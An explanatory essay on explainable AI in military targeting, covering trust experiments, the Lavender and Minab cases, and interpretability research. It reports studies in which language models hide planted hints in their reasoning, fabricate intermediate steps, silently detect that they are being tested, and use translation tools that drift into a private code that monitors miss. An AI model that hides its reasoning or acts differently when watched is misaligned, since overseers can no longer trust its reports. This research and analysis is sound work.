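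The largest of the military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), tested features described as explainable AI. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explainable AI features reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

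Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Giving them "more detailed information" eliminated the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

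The extra information appears to have been source evidence. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says the second experiment's scenarios included "three points of source data" and attributes the change to greater transparency about inputs. If that description is right, participants saw some of the intelligence behind a recommendation but not how the system had weighed it, so the result is not evidence for the methods DARPA funded. The choice of evidence could also mislead if it included three items that supported a strike and omitted a fourth that weighed against it.

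The result also does not establish that the participants decided better. In a hypothetical set of 20 recommended strikes, ten are sound and ten mistaken. Officers approve 12 when a human analyst recommends them and eight when the software does. With more evidence on the screen, they approve 12 in both cases. The gap closes whether the four additional strikes are sound or mistaken. The evidence has helped if they are sound, but if they are mistaken, it has led the officers to approve four attacks they would otherwise have refused.

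For the same reason, a lower approval rate for the software shows that participants preferred human analysts, but not that they rejected the software's advice more often than its accuracy warranted. An experimenter could show that only by knowing which recommendations were right. This was possible with West Point's aircraft, but a judgement of proportionality may have no correct answer.

### The reported approvals in Gaza

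Some reports from the war in Gaza suggest little reluctance to trust the software. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly gave each resident a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by another reader of Schneier's blog, cites reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft attributes the account of approvals within seconds to +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication, and calls the approvals rubber-stamping.

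The Israeli military said that +972 had exaggerated the role and impact of its AI tools, according to Responsible Statecraft. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma's summary in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* article from December 2024, also judge the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

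The reports, if accurate, need not contradict the experiment. The reader who quoted the passage wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Someone working through hundreds of names may also be less careful than someone considering one scenario in a survey. An operator who distrusts the software may still approve its suggestions because the unit's procedures require it. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can lead personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual has automation bias. An explanation on the operator's screen would do little to change that, because the senior officers who set the procedures are the people to persuade.

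### Would training do more?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that soldiers need predictable systems and training more than explanations. Several of these results support him. The after-action review helped people who already had the explanations. Druce and colleagues concluded from their experiment that people may work better with a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI than with a complex one. An article in *JUSTICE*, a magazine for Jewish lawyers and jurists, recommends simulations that teach commanders to evaluate a system's behaviour and recognise anomalies, along with procedures that encourage critical use. It cites the Israeli military's practice as an example.

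The Charles River players did not improve significantly until they saw explanations, so practice alone was not enough to teach them the AI's hidden faults. They received the explanations during training, when they studied recorded games and learned the conditions under which the AI failed. They then used that knowledge in new games without having to read explanations as they played. Armed forces could do the same before an operation, although they would have to repeat the training whenever a vendor's update changed how the system behaved.

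Suppose a commander learns from such training that the system is wrong about one building in ten in dense cities. The commander still needs evidence about a particular building to know whether the system is wrong about it.

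## Whether interpretability research can yet explain a targeting recommendation

A language model could give a commander a written explanation, in ordinary sentences, of why a building is on the target list, which a heat map cannot do. According to press reports, Maven, the US military's targeting software, was used in the 2026 war with Iran, but no official finding made public so far explains what a language model contributed to its recommendations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. How well human approval works as a control depends partly on whether the reasons shown to the commander are the ones that produced the recommendation, and the evidence on that comes from civilian tests.

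### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test its faithfulness with a planted hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
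4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The AI company Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. These models mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, and the rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

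The rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that suggest an answer someone else favours. A staff officer who types "we think this is the command post" is giving this kind of hint.

Young also used a keyword search to look for acknowledgements of the hint in the model's working notes and in its answers to the user. The search found them in about 87.5 per cent of the notes but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement. The gap could also arise simply because answers are brief, but either way a commander who reads only the answer misses the information.

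Other tests gave similar results. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The written steps for opposite answers were 96 per cent as similar to each other as the steps for matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that write down a wrong step in a maths problem but still reach the right answer because they correct the error without writing down the correction.

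*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. Suppose a model is given a staff note that calls a building a command post, then finds an antenna in the images and gives the antenna as its reason. The antenna may have settled the answer. But the commander would still want to know that the model had seen the note, because otherwise the note and the model's answer would look like two independent judgements.

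*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. On other questions, models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A paragraph justifying the label a model gave a building is probably closer to the second case.

Newer models also rely less on written reasoning steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An armed force that upgraded to a newer model could therefore get less informative reasons for its recommendations, even if the recommendations improved.

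### Tracing the computation

Mechanistic interpretability examines the network itself rather than the model's written reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

A single neuron usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a stand-in model that approximately reproduces the network's calculations using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to one concept. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the answer, and discarded the weak connections. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in's calculation, so they checked it against the real model by suppressing or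 swapping features there and watching whether the output changed as expected from the diagram.

The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted how a change inside the model would affect its answer, then made the change.

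The same method showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to add and to describe addition separately, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

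In another test, the team gave the model a problem it could not solve and a suggested answer of 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as its intermediate result, as if it had calculated that from the problem. Tracing revealed this, but the researchers already suspected it, and the method could not show why the model paid attention to the suggestion.

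A medical example is the closest to decision support. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. It had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fitted the alternative diagnosis of gallbladder or bile duct disease. A commander would find a similar account of a suspected command post useful. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it does not justify trusting medical answers without a human expert.

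"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, its diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The paper acknowledges that its published examples are successes, so they make the method look more effective than it would be on an arbitrary case.

### Translating internal activity into text

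Diagrams like these need trained researchers to interpret them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges. The company's newer method produces sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns the numbers inside the target model into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards more accurate recovery.

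During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not write this down. The team confirmed the findings by other means.

However, training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be recovered, whether or not those descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with a translator that began with entirely implausible statements. After training, it recovered the numbers almost as well as a normal one, while 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. The statements had in effect become a private code between the two copies. An officer reading a fluent translation could not detect a subtler version of the same fault.

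*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested what matters most for a commander, which is whether such tools help anyone predict what would change a model's output. The false radio report raised the same question. An AI system read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour, then tried again with one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, including the text translator. None of the tools improved its predictions. The translations usually mentioned both the edited item and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered.

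The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an investigator had to find an unusual behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. These tools seem better at detecting that something is wrong with a model than at identifying what drove one ordinary answer.

Editing the prompt and running the model again worked well. One model was wrong about what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed two of the code's parameters, the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing it. A full investigation took 5 to 15 such edits and cost one or two dollars. A staff could test the effect of the radio report in the same way, by removing it from a language model's prompt, but would need to run each version several times because the answers vary.

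Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand networks fully and now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. If developers will not yet rely mainly on these tools to catch misbehaviour in their own models, an officer has little reason to rely on them when deciding on a strike.

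### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI system Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's part in the strike remains unresolved.

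*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, in which officials involved in the inquiry cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. If the images were outdated, even a perfectly faithful explanation might not have saved the school, because it would have correctly traced the recommendation to what the images showed. The date of the images would have been more useful to the commander, and displaying it requires no interpretability research.

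A targeting system may also pass a case through several models. For example, one network might label a building, a second program match the label with intercepts, a third rank the site, and a language model write the summary. Even if the language model's reasons are faithful, they can only start from the label it received. Someone would have to trace each model separately and then work out how an error in one affected the next. The research described above examined one language model at a time and was not done under time pressure. A commander with minutes to decide would also need a quick way to check the explanation, and none of these methods provides one.

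### Agreement in place of explanation

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, expect advanced AI to propose strategies that are better than a commander's own and, for the same reason, harder to understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. They argue that any explanation simple enough to follow in real time risks being a comforting story, and that nobody could verify it fast enough. They would therefore stop asking for explanations in such conditions.

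One proposed alternative to explaining a targeting recommendation is to give the same problem to several independently developed AIs. If their answers agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they differ, humans investigate. The idea comes from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when separately calculated firing data match.

The evidence on stated reasons supports the doubts about explanation, but the argument about creativity fits targeting badly. A campaign plan might be both brilliant and baffling, but whether a building is a command post is a question of fact, and a good answer should rest on evidence that an analyst can recognise. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn which strange moves work by playing itself millions of times, but it cannot practise war this way.

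The artillery comparison is also weak because two teams that calculate from the same wrong coordinates will agree, and the shells will land in the wrong place. Their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after Minab. Such a check can catch an outdated image only if the AI has something newer to compare it with.

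If three systems each wrongly label 10 per cent of civilian buildings as command posts, and their errors are independent, all three will mislabel one civilian building in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each system's errors come from outdated images that all three use, they will all mislabel about 50 in 1,000, and their agreement will make those recommendations look safer.

Hill and Blair do not measure how often different AIs make the same mistake. Young's experiment gives a partial answer. Judging by the totals, planted hints changed the answer in about 29 per cent of the hinted runs, and the models came from nine different developers, so separate development did not protect them from a misleading input. But the totals do not show how often two models got the same question wrong, which is the figure the proposal needs. Shared training data could also lead to shared mistakes, since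 networks trained on the same radar images would probably all learn to rely on the background.

The other half of the proposal is more persuasive. Disagreement between systems is a quick and easy sign that a case needs a human, and no one has to understand how the systems work to use it. But agreement between systems can't replace a judgement of proportionality.

Hill and Blair also say that trust comes from results. Few results are public, and in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

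### Human reasons

Commanders already act on the advice of people who cannot fully explain themselves. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), a military lawyer's case for explainable AI, describes a human version of the hint test. People who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Asked why, they said they liked the box or their mother used it, and none mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to justify the choice. When the researcher secretly swapped the pictures, people noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they had not made.

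Kovite describes a 2011 air strike in Afghanistan that US soldiers called in on what they took for armed men building a fighting position. They were actually girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack there every day of the previous week, which probably shaped what they saw. Kovite hoped that explainable AI would be easier to correct than people.

The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who holds software to a standard of self-knowledge that no analyst meets. It gives less support to Kovite's hope, which depended on DARPA's program succeeding and on explanations being faithful. Language models, like people, tend to give respectable reasons for answers they reached in other ways. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a paper about AI accounts of human choices, suggests checking whether a narrator who knew only the decision could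 have produced equally good reasons. If a second language model can justify a recommendation just as convincingly after the fact, how convincing the first model's explanation is gives no evidence of how it reached its answer.

A commander usually knows more about an analyst than about a piece of software, including which mistakes the analyst tends to make. One advantage of software is that a staff can rerun it without a particular report, while an analyst cannot forget a report on request.

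### Managing without an explanation

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in 2025 that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. It also doubted that AI can predict an enemy's behaviour well, because combat data are scarce and human behaviour does not follow physical laws.

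Its advice is mostly about organisation. Commanders should decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system. Operators should train on the system's limits and, if they take part in lethal operations, pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record software faults and user mistakes.

A unit could follow all of this advice without being able to explain a single targeting recommendation, but the advice can still affect what evidence the commander sees. Under CSET's first recommendation, for example, a commander could forbid using a system on any site whose latest image is older than a set number of days.
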